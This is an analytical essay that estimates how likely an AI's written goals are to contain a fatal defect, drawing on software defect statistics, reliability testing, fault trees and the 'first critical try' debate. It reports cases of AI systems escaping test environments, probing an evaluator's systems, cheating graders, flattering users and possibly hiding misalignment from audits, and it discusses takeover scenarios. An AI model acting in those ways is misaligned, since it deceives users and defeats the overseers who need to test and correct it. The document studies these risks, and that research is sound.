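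Flaws in a task can also provoke behaviour that nobody was testing for. AISI once misconfigured a task so that it had no solution. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. It also mentions research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. If that is common, flaws in graders are not independent of models' readiness to exploit them, because the flaws help to create that readiness.

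All of these rates depend on how hard someone looks for errors. The US standards agency NIST warns that its counts cover only what its review tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. In coding, for example, Dan and colleagues report that one leading model had copied published solutions from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the site, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

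### Contradictions in written behaviour documents

Developers also describe in ordinary English how a model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Companies use these documents in training, which makes the documents goal specifications. A grader that checks a model's behavior against them has to interpret prose.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations where model specs fail. They took a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, paired them at random, and had AI models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a manager with a board meeting in half an hour asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve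 the company's IT costs. The model has to either mislead the board or disregard a clear instruction by adding caveats.

Twelve models answered more than 300,000 of these requests. An AI system scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of the scores measured disagreement. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. Disagreement between different companies' models is weak evidence of errors in the goals, since the companies want different things from their models. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at five OpenAI models that shared one Model Spec, and had three AI judges read the whole document and vote on whether each answer complied.

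| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one of the five models fell short | All five fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

A single model's failure to comply with its principles may be due to its training, but if five models give quite different answers and none complies, there may be no answer that would comply. Zhang and colleagues read such cases and found principles that contradict each other or allow more than one interpretation. The same kind of comparison would have helped the 52 programmers who wrote programs to issue speeding tickets.

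The three judges also disagreed with one another. Any two reached the same verdict only about 70% of the time, often because they interpreted a principle differently. This makes the percentages rough, but it also shows that the document leaves some of its principles open to interpretation. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that where principles conflict or don't cover a case, the people who rank answers and the training algorithm determine what the AI learns, and so unintentionally supply part of the specification.

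Every request in the sample was written to cause a conflict, so the 1.1% is not a failure rate for ordinary use. It also does not give the number of defects in the Model Spec, because hundreds of troublesome requests might come from a handful of contradictions. The study does show that a document published and revised by a leading company still contained contradictions that outsiders could find by an automatic search. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a way to turn developers' written claims about safety into tests, but some of those claims concern training methods or internal safeguards, which nobody can check by questioning the finished model.

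### A model that flattered its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most detailed account by a developer of an error that reached the public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

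OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

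The Model Spec already discouraged flattery, so the written goal was right but the reward didn't match it. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured flattery. A small number of users tried it and seemed to like it. However, that trial relied on users' approval, which the new reward also encouraged, so the trial and the reward had a common-cause error. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The Mars Climate Orbiter error also went uncorrected despite a correct specification and a few people's doubts.

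OpenAI corrected the error quickly, and the whole episode lasted around five days. The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The software developer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage. The quick correction was possible because an older model still worked, users complained, and the system could not resist replacement.

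One case can't supply a rate. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, which is far too few to calculate one from, and companies choose which of their mistakes to explain. Longer lists of failures can't supply a rate either, because, like Prokop's list of aerospace failures, they leave out the systems that worked. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) has this limitation. It collects dozens of incidents, including one in which two goals were badly balanced: a self-driving Uber car treated a pedestrian as a false alarm because reacting to too many false alarms had made the ride jerky.

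### The rewrites of 2026

The two best-known documents on how AI models should behave both changed substantially in 2026. In January, Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles for Claude with a new constitution that explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. In October, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

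Within a few years of writing down what they wanted, two well-funded companies both decided that they needed a different kind of document. These rewrites are consistent with the argument, but they don't prove that the earlier versions had failed. Detailed rules may have suited models that could not be trusted to interpret a broad value, in which case the requirements changed along with the systems. The old documents also caused no irreversible harm before the companies replaced them, and most useful software has improved through the same kind of revision.

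The record of graders suggests more caution about how well iteration works. SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and the repaired Pro were each meant to fix known problems, and auditors found serious flaws in all three. Repairs can also introduce new errors. When Rajan had an AI model write new tests to close loopholes, 62% of those tests rejected the correct solution. Another benchmark's maintainers corrected about 30% of its tasks, yet the new version still had all four of the flaws that Rajan had linked to passes given in error. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) notes that tasks that depend on live online services can change after an audit, so even a sound grader can go wrong later. People are clearly getting better at finding these errors, but it is much less clear that the number left is approaching zero, especially when each stronger model can reach flaws that the last one missed.

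Relying on explained values should reduce errors in cases that a rule's author never imagined, because a model that understands why the rule exists can handle them, as Nay argued about legal standards. But it also makes mistakes harder to detect. AI judges already disagreed about 30% of the time over whether an answer complied with the older and more detailed Model Spec, and auditors can find fewer definite violations when a document has fewer definite rules. A later stress test might therefore find fewer contradictions even if the models' behaviour had come no closer to what people want.

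Anthropic's new constitution also includes instructions for Claude in case the constitution itself is flawed. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety before ethics, where safety means not undermining appropriate human oversight during this phase of AI development. Anthropic's stated reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Anthropic is in effect assuming that its first attempt contains errors and trying to keep a second attempt possible. But the instruction to accept correction is also part of the specification, and Claude has to learn it through the same kind of training that produced the errors.

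## From defect counts to the odds of a correct goal

Defect counts alone aren't enough to estimate the chance that a goal specification contains no fatal defect. That chance also depends on the size of the specification and the share of its defects that would be fatal, and nobody has measured either.

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, set out the basic arithmetic while arguing that programmers underestimate the difficulty of large programs. Suppose a program has *N* components, each correct with probability *p*. If mistakes in different components are independent, the probability that the whole program is correct is about

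*P* = *p*^*N*.

Meyer shows how quickly a program's chance of being correct falls as the number of components grows. If each component has a 99.9% chance of being correct, a program with 1,000 components has a 37% chance, and one with 5,000 has about a 0.7% chance. For a program with 5,000 components to have even odds, each component would need a 99.986% chance.

### Counting only fatal defects

Dijkstra's formula treats any mistake as a failure of the whole program. A goal specification could contain harmless defects and still be safe, so the calculation should count only fatal ones. Let *m* be the expected number of defects and *q* the share of them that would be fatal. The expected number of fatal defects is then *mq*. If defects occur independently, the chance that there are no fatal ones is

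*P*(no fatal defect) = e^(−*mq*),

where e is about 2.718. This is Dijkstra's formula in another form. Divide the specification into *N* small parts, each with a chance *mq*/*N* of containing a fatal defect. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *mq*/*N*)^*N*, which approaches e^(−*mq*) as the parts get smaller.

Suppose a goal specification is comparable to a program of 10,000 lines. At 4.3 defects per KLOC, the median in Shah and colleagues' survey, it would have 43 defects. If 1% of defects are fatal, it would have 0.43 fatal defects on average and about a 65% chance of having none. If 10% are fatal, the average rises to 4.3 and the chance of having none drops to about 1.4%. Very careful writers might get the density down to 0.1 per KLOC, or an average of one defect in the whole specification. The chance of having no fatal defects would then be about 90%, even if 10% of defects were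 fatal.

The table gives the chance of no fatal defect for more combinations, still assuming 10,000 lines.

| Defects per KLOC | Expected defects | If 0.1% are fatal | If 1% are fatal | If 10% are fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 1 | 10 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 4.3 | 43 | 96% | 65% | 1.4% |
| 25 | 250 | 78% | 8% | Below 0.1% |

The formula multiplies density, size and fatal share, so a tenfold error in any of them has the same effect. But people know much more about density than about the other two. Most projects in the survey had between 1 and 25 defects per KLOC, while nobody has observed a fatal defect in an AI's goals.

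Some figures from software could serve as estimates of the fatal share, *q*, but none measures irreversible harm. In Adams's data, about 0.3% of defects caused most of the downtime, and using that figure for *q* gives an 88% chance of no fatal defect among 43. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, which would give a 55% chance. The true share for a powerful AI could be far below or far above both figures.

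Some writers put the share of defects that would be fatal close to 100%. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that there is no such thing as partial safety when a system could have existential impacts. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs a similar argument by Yampolskiy, in which guaranteeing permanent safety means creating the most complex software ever without bugs and keeping it that way for a hundred years or more. If every defect were fatal, a specification with 43 expected defects would almost certainly fail. The need to keep the software free of bugs would lower the odds further, because even a 1% risk of introducing a fatal defect each year leaves only a 37% chance of getting through a century without one.

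The assumed size matters as much. With 4.3 defects per KLOC and a fatal share of 1%, the chance of no fatal defect is 96% for 1,000 lines, 65% for 10,000 and 1.4% for 100,000. It isn't clear which size fits a goal specification. A reward function may take one line to write but rely on a grader with thousands of tests. A document such as Anthropic's constitution is much shorter than most large programs, but its meaning depends on what a model has learned about the words in it. Malaiya's formula also suggests that scaling by length underestimates the defects in a short text.

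The estimate can avoid lines of code by starting from the spacecraft that Lutz and Mikulski studied, which had about 1.6 missing requirements each after thorough testing. With *m* at 1.6, the chance of no fatal defect is 85% if a tenth of such gaps are fatal, 45% if half are and 20% if all are. These figures vary less than those based on defect density because they exclude the many trivial defects that a density includes. But they assume an AI's goals are about as hard to specify as a spacecraft's software, which is also unknown.

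The formula can also be solved for the share of defects that would have to be fatal to produce a given chance of failure. With 43 defects, a 50% chance of failure requires a fatal share of only 1.6%. Karnofsky's 90%, if it came entirely from defects in the goal, would require 5.4%, or about one defect in 19. So if the specification has dozens of defects, failure can be likely even when only a small share of them are fatal.

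### Projects that differ

The calculation so far assumes that every project has the same expected number of fatal defects. Suppose instead that half of all organisations are careful and leave 0.1 fatal defects on average, while the other half are careless and leave 8.5. The overall average is still 4.3. A careful organisation has a 90% chance of leaving none and a careless one has almost no chance, so an organisation picked at random has about a 45% chance of leaving none, compared with 1.4% if all organisations were alike.

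Any variation between projects has this effect when the average stays the same, because the good projects raise the chance by more than the bad ones can lower it. Statisticians often model such variation with a gamma distribution, which allows each project its own rate of defects. The chance of no fatal defect then becomes

(1 + *mq*/*k*)^(−*k*),

where a smaller *k* means more variation. With 4.3 fatal defects on average, the chance is about 32% if *k* is 0.5 and 4.5% if *k* is 5. As *k* grows, it approaches the original 1.4%.

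The software survey gives a rough estimate of *k*. In a gamma distribution, *k* is the square of the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation. The surveyed densities had a mean of 7.47 and a standard deviation of 7.99, so *k* would be about 0.87 and the chance about 21%. That chance is probably too high, because some of the variation comes from differences in how people counted lines and defects. It also uses the survey's median density, 4.3, although the formula requires the mean. Using the mean, with 10% of defects fatal, lowers the chance to about 14%.

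Uncertainty about the fatal share works the same way. If someone thinks *q* is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, their estimate of the chance of no fatal defect among 43 should be the average of the chances for those two values, 65% and 1.4%, which is 33%. Using the average *q*, 5.5%, would wrongly give 9%. Most of the 33% comes from the possibility that *q* is low, so learning the true value would move the estimate far up or down.

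Optimistic results are less sensitive to these assumptions than pessimistic ones. Whether or not the defects are independent, the probability of at least one fatal defect can't exceed the expected number of them. If the expected number is 0.1, the chance of having none is at least 90%; if it is 0.43, the chance is at least 57%. An expected number of 4.3 doesn't usefully limit the probability, because a few terrible projects could account for nearly all the fatal defects.

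### What testing can show

Developers may not be able to replace these estimates by testing the AI and measuring how often it fails. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. His example was an ordinary circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years, so any practical test would cover a negligible fraction of them.

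Testing can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects. It approximates the failure rate at which *n* trials would have a 5% chance of producing no failures. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is just under 1% for 300 trials.

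If an AI completes a million representative test tasks without causing a disaster, the rule puts its disaster rate below about three in a million. But at a rate just under that limit, it would cause nearly 3,000 disasters over its next billion tasks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that detecting no side effects does not prove a treatment has none, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to an AI whose failures might be hard to recognise.

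*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average about once every 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

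Repairing each bug as it appears does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli use data from an earlier experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first correction and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. Nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long.

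Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone should conclude from a program that has never failed. Suppose that a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and that the observer had no idea of its failure rate beforehand. The probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is then

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. The mathematics is the same as for projects that differ, with the observer's uncertainty about one program's failure rate replacing the variation between projects.

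An observer with good reasons to expect reliability can be more confident, but a short test adds little to those reasons. Anyone who believes, after a thousand-hour test, that a program will typically run for a million hours must have more or less believed it before the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether a developer's track record could justify such a belief. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes in a row give 90%, and it takes 98 to reach 99%. They say even this is probably too optimistic, because the next product may not be similar enough to the earlier ones. That problem would be extreme for an AI much more powerful than its predecessors.

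Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives only one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they can check the same requirement in about 16 days. Similarly, if a powerful AI would face only a few decisions that could lead to an irreversible disaster, developers could simulate such decisions millions of times. This would work only if the simulations closely resembled the real decisions and somebody could judge whether each choice was right. Butler and Finelli point out that judging a program's answer often takes longer than producing it.

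Faster computers have made that second difficulty more important. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found the basic message of their argument still valid two decades later. They agreed that developers could now simulate far more testing, but this shifted the doubt to whether the testing system, including the part that decides which outputs are correct, could be trusted. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

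The 2011 article distinguishes two claims that people often confuse: that a program fails very rarely, and that it has no faults. Good development practices are mainly evidence for the second claim, whose probability Littlewood and Strigini call the "probability of perfection". The formula e^(−*mq*) estimates a similar probability but ignores harmless defects. Such a probability can be fairly high even when no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate a very low failure rate.

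Passing tests can raise the probability that a goal has no fatal defect, by an amount that depends on how likely the tests were to expose one. Suppose that probability is 65% before testing. If the tests had a 90% chance of exposing any fatal defect, passing them raises it to 95%. If they had a 10% chance, passing them raises it only to 67%. If a fatal defect has no effect until an AI is powerful enough to escape correction, earlier tests would have a 10% chance or less of exposing it, however many the AI had passed.

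### Other ways for safe goals to fail

An attempt to give an AI safe goals could fail in more ways than a defect count covers. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, set out a wider range of failures in a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how smaller failures combine into a large one. The tree concerns an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities, a process they call "takeoff".

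In this model, a catastrophe requires six conditions. Such a takeoff must be possible, somebody must build an AI capable of it, and attempts to contain the AI must fail. Human attempts to make its goals safe must also fail, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it from acting on them.

Further down the tree, a single failure can be enough. Barrett and Baum list five ways in which an attempt to make the goals safe could go wrong:

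- Nobody makes the attempt.
- The theory is mistaken, so the designers choose a goal that turns out to be unsafe.
- The theory is sound, but a coding error or hardware fault spoils its implementation.
- An adversary interferes, such as a rogue member of the team or a competitor.
- Something else goes wrong.

Each could happen before or during takeoff, which makes ten routes to failure. If each route had an independent probability of 5%, the attempt would fail about 40% of the time. The software record mostly covers mistaken theory, which resembles a requirements error, and faulty implementation. It provides little evidence about whether anybody will make a serious attempt or whether an adversary will interfere, so even a perfect estimate of *mq* would leave out part of the risk.

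The upper half of the tree affects *q* instead. A flaw that people could contain in time is not fatal, so better containment lowers the fatal share even if the specification has just as many defects.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, and in places they could not decide how the parts of the tree fit together. They list four kinds of measure that developers could build into an AI before takeoff: safe goals, goals that stay the same as it improves, openness to further training, and anything else. Any one of these might be enough, or an AI might need all four, so the diagram marks the connection "AND/OR?". If each measure had an independent 20% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure would be 0.16% if any one was enough and 59% if all four were necessary. Better defect counts would not settle whether an AI needs one measure or all four.

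Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, later assigned illustrative probabilities to part of the tree. They compared the views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, making their own estimates of the probabilities from what each had written.

| Condition | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view |
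|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Humans fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0.51 | 0.10 |

Bostrom and Goertzel differ over containment because they disagree about testing. Bostrom expects an AI with bad values could learn to behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Goertzel thinks it would reveal those values before it was clever enough to hide them. Baum and colleagues found Goertzel more convincing on this point and on how hard it is to give an AI safe goals, but they shared Bostrom's doubt that an AI would improve its own goals. Their combined estimate was about 0.25.

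They made the estimates behind the 0.25 figure with little effort, and some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They also set the probabilities of the other three conditions to 1 for convenience, although they thought it far from certain that anyone would build such an AI. For these reasons they thought 0.25 was probably an overestimate, but they accepted that people with views other than Bostrom's and Goertzel's could put the figure almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

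The probabilities of failing to give an AI safe goals, 0.9 on Bostrom's view and 0.4 on Goertzel's, are easier to compare as expected numbers of fatal defects. If defects were the only cause of failure, 0.9 would correspond to an expected 2.3 fatal defects and 0.4 to about 0.5. With 43 defects in total, the fatal share would be 5.4% on Bostrom's view and 1.2% on Goertzel's. So although the two seem to disagree sharply about the odds, their fatal shares could differ by a factor of less than five, which is much less than the uncertainty about the true share.

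Multiplying the probabilities also hides connections between them. Baum and colleagues give the example of strictly isolating an AI from the outside world, which makes containment less likely to fail but may also deprive the AI of the contact with people from which it could learn what they value. In that case, stricter isolation would lower one probability in the calculation and raise another, so the total risk could rise or fall.

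## Whether there is only one attempt

A fatal defect in an AI's goals would matter much less if people could correct it after seeing what it did. Premise 4 is that they could not. Yudkowsky accepted in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers can learn many things from weaker systems, whose failures people would survive. But he argued that if the first system able to kill everyone has the wrong goals, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. He thought that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

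In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) agreed that there would be a first critical try. But he complained that Yudkowsky often conflated this with the claim that experiments and failures before that try can't teach anyone anything about alignment. Christiano expected to learn a lot from them. For example, researchers can already build small models of alignment failures, and can set standards for understanding an AI's inner workings that they do not yet meet.

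Christiano worried that nothing would force companies to use this evidence. A program that crashes has to be fixed before anyone will buy it, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they could reach the critical try with it still unsolved. He thought this made the task vastly harder institutionally but not so much harder scientifically.

### What makes a try critical

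A try can be critical without being dangerous. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) gives the example of sipping from a newly bought bottle of water. If the water were poisoned, the drinker would get no second attempt, but hardly anyone worries because poisoned bottles are so rare. People also succeed at difficult critical tries, such as the Moon landing, usually by practising in safer conditions similar enough for them to learn what they need. Much of the fear about AI therefore depends on the further claim that developers will learn too little from safe practice.

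Carlsmith places the first critical try at the point where AIs could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. Until then, people are safe because a takeover would fail, but afterward their safety depends on what the AIs choose to do. AIs could reach this point in four ways, and some are easier to prevent than others.

| Situation | What a disaster would require | Prospects for prevention |
|---|---|---|
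| One AI could take over alone | That AI tries | Fairly good, if the rest of the world stays powerful enough relative to any one AI |
| Several AIs could take over by coordinating | All of them try, together | Worse, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Several AIs could disempower people by seeking power separately, within a short time | All of them do so at about the same time | Worst, because cutting off communication between the AIs would not help |
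| The same, over a long time | All of them do so eventually | Better, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to make sure that no single AI can ever take over. If they succeeded, a defect in one AI's goals would no longer be fatal by itself. This protection would be weaker if many AIs shared a goal specification, since they would also share its defects, much as the backup unit on Ariane 5 shared the main unit's error. Carlsmith points out that a war or natural disaster could give many AIs a reason to seek power at the same time, even if they never communicated.

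Developers may also make a critical try without knowing it. An AI's chance of succeeding at a takeover could rise gradually from one model to the next, with no obvious point at which it becomes dangerous. A commenter on the essay described a hypothetical case without an AI takeover, in which people start a process that they could stop in principle, such as a huge acceleration of research by AI, but never stop it.

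### Many corrections in one attempt

Yudkowsky returned to the premise in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He denies that he ever proposed to solve alignment by pure theory, and he argues that people can make many corrections during a project and still get only one attempt at the project as a whole. The founders of a shoe company can design and discard dozens of shoes, but they usually get one chance to make the company succeed before the money runs out.

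His longest example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. French planners had learned from the First World War. They left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to take at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross it, which would give the French time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through quickly enough to defeat France. The French had made many separate decisions and could watch the invasion as it happened, but anything they learned from it came too late.

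Yudkowsky also warns against relying on a means of correction, because it can fail too, as it did on Viking 1. He compares such safeguards to an aircraft's wings, which hold it up without making it weightless. He says the same of proposals to have several AIs keep each other in check, because if the arrangement fails badly enough, nobody gets to design a better one. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks safeguards eliminate the critical try, though safeguards can still make a disaster much less likely.

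Having only one attempt does not mean that the attempt will probably fail. A commenter pointed out that Germany also had only one attempt in 1940, and its plan worked. The commenter thinks the danger comes from the difference between safe tests and the real event, together with the difficulty of the problem itself.

Another commenter asked whether the premise adds anything, since extinction is irreversible whatever causes it. The most helpful answer used the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. If a mission to deflect the asteroid fails, people can send another as long as there is time. But launching a powerful AI with the wrong goals could itself prevent another attempt.

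### How much the earlier tries teach

Much of the discussion beneath *Irretrievability* was about whether Christiano and others had misrepresented Yudkowsky. One of Yudkowsky's defenders thought they had answered the wrong question. On this reading, Yudkowsky is asking whether developers will learn *enough* from weaker systems. Similarly, if someone asks whether this month's sales of paintings will cover the rent, it doesn't help to explain that selling paintings brings in money.

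Several commenters concluded that the real disagreement was over how much of the evidence from earlier systems carries over to dangerous ones, which they thought the essay could not settle. One of them, the alignment researcher Sam Marks, had complained in 2022 that talk of a "first critical try" downplays trial and error on tries that aren't critical. He now wrote that there will be critical tries, but that work with weaker AIs can substantially reduce the chance of catastrophe. Developers could study alignment on those AIs, use them for further research, and strengthen society's defences. The benefit would depend on how much time developers had, how well they used it, and how similar the weaker AIs were to their successors.

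Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treated "first" as a matter of degree. Sending a rocket into orbit when nothing has ever left the atmosphere is very much a first try, while sending new astronauts in a capsule identical to ten that have returned safely is hardly one. Kokotajlo expects a powerful AI to be much closer to the rocket example, because it might have a new design, recognise that it was no longer in a test, or change its mind after exposure to arguments that never came up in testing.

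Kokotajlo also expects more than one critical try, because each generation of AI may help to build the next. Kokotajlo would give a single critical try about a two in three chance of success if nothing went wrong except the usual overoptimism. If the tries were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 56% over two tries and 80% over four.

Assuming that attempts are independent probably makes these figures too high. Carlsmith notes in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that a first success is evidence that the method works, and may also provide a powerful AI that can help with the next attempt. Kokotajlo's overall estimate is still an 80% or 90% chance of failure if companies race ahead as they now plan to. The largest reason for that estimate is the race, rather than having only one attempt.

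### Three meanings of "first try"

Software defect rates can't be applied to a first critical try until it is clear what "first" means. *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* compares the problem to programming, where software very rarely works on the first test. Yudkowsky's remark about programmers who could compile their code only once relies on the same comparison. But software also has a first release, after its makers have tested it, and a first use under conditions they never tested.

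| Meaning of "first try" | What the developers have done beforehand | Matching figures |
|---|---|---|
| First compile or first run | Written the program | 10 to 20 defects per KLOC found in Microsoft's in-house testing; about 18 per KLOC found in seL4's C code by the end of its verification |
| First release | Tested and corrected it | A median of 4.3 defects per KLOC in Shah and colleagues' survey; 0.5 in Microsoft's released products |
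| First use under new conditions | Tested it, and perhaps used it successfully elsewhere | About 1.6 missing requirements per spacecraft, exposed in flight; failure rates of about 45% for maiden flights and 10% for early flights of new or modified rockets by experienced American builders |

The first meaning makes failure look almost certain, but it leaves out the testing that both sides expect. First release is a better match. Its figures already reflect ordinary testing, so anyone who lowers the figure of 4.3 defects per KLOC to account for those tests is counting them twice.

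Release figures can still be too optimistic for a critical try, because they mostly describe software whose users do roughly what its testers did. The guidance software that failed on Ariane 5, for example, had first been released years earlier. A powerful AI that had behaved well in tests and limited use would be in a similar position when it first had the chance to take over. This third meaning also has the poorest data, since the rocket figures include hardware failures and the data on missing requirements come from only seven spacecraft.

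A rough calculation shows how much the chance of having no fatal defects depends on how closely tests match use. Microsoft's figures imply that testing removed at least 95% of the defects. Suppose a goal specification starts with 100 defects, ten of them fatal (both numbers are invented), and testing removes 95% of the fatal ones. That leaves half a fatal defect on average, and e^(−0.5) gives a 61% chance of having none. If testing on weaker systems removes 80% of the fatal defects, two remain on average and the chance falls to 14%. At 50%, five remain and the chance is 0.7%. Marks and Yudkowsky could agree on the starting numbers and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about what share of the fatal defects weaker systems would reveal.

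### Catching mistakes and retraining

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) sets out a plan that openly relies on trial and error. Developers train a model and then audit it in several ways at once, for instance by examining its internal workings and by trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. When a version passes, they begin to release it but keep monitoring it, and if they see a serious warning sign, they go back to looking for the cause.

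The plan depends on the predictions that the loop will end after a fairly small number of rounds and that a model that gets through will very probably be aligned. Anthropic is not certain of either. As a small example of the loop, Anthropic describes finding that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, and partly fixing this by changing the training.

Repeating the loop creates a problem of its own, because it keeps going until some model passes, whether that model is aligned or merely good at evading the audits. Suppose each round produces an aligned model with probability *p*, aligned models always pass, and misaligned ones pass with probability *e*. The probability that the model that finally passes is misaligned is then

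(1 − *p*)*e* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*e*).

If *e* is 1% and half of all rounds produce an aligned model, this comes to about 1%. If only one round in a hundred does, it comes to about 50%, even though the audits are just as good. The loop would then take about 50 rounds on average instead of two, so a long series of failed rounds should itself be alarming. Anthropic thinks that developers with excellent versions of all its proposed audits might be able to run the loop thousands of times, but that with only two or three audits and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could be too many.

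Like Karnofsky's 100 checkers, the audits need to make different mistakes from one another. A model that could tell when it was being audited might pass them all. To look for such gaps, Anthropic wants researchers who know every audit to build deliberately misaligned models and try to get them past the audits. If the researchers fail, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because many other misaligned models are possible.

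Anthropic limits the plan to AI at about the level of a human expert. It expects both predictions to become less reliable for systems that reason much better than people, and hopes that by then earlier AIs will be doing much of the safety research. Under this plan, people would still face a critical try with a more powerful system, but they would have better help preparing for it.

Developing AI gradually could also make each new attempt less different from the ones before it. Christiano argued in 2022 that developers would train AI continuously as its intelligence increased, so their methods would never have to work across one drastic jump. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* applies this argument to OpenAI's models. Methods that worked on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4, as long as developers can handle the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then the next one. NASA similarly moved Parker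 Solar Probe closer to the Sun in stages.

One commenter replied that the steps are not going well. According to this commenter, Anthropic's own reports justify less confidence in each new model's alignment than in the last one's, because Anthropic's methods rely partly on models being unable to hide misalignment, and that is becoming harder to assume. Parker's engineers did not have this problem, because the heat on their shield was the same whether or not they were measuring it.

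### Conditions that nobody can rehearse

Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test an AI only in situations where bad behaviour would do limited harm, but they need it to behave well in situations where it could take over. They can't check this directly without giving it a real opportunity to take over.

More capable AI makes the problem worse, because fewer situations remain safe to test. An AI that was extremely good at manipulating people might be dangerous in any long conversation. Other situations may be safe but not yet possible to create, such as showing an AI a real cure for cancer. Even when developers can run a test, they may be unable to judge the result, for example when they don't know whether an answer is honest.

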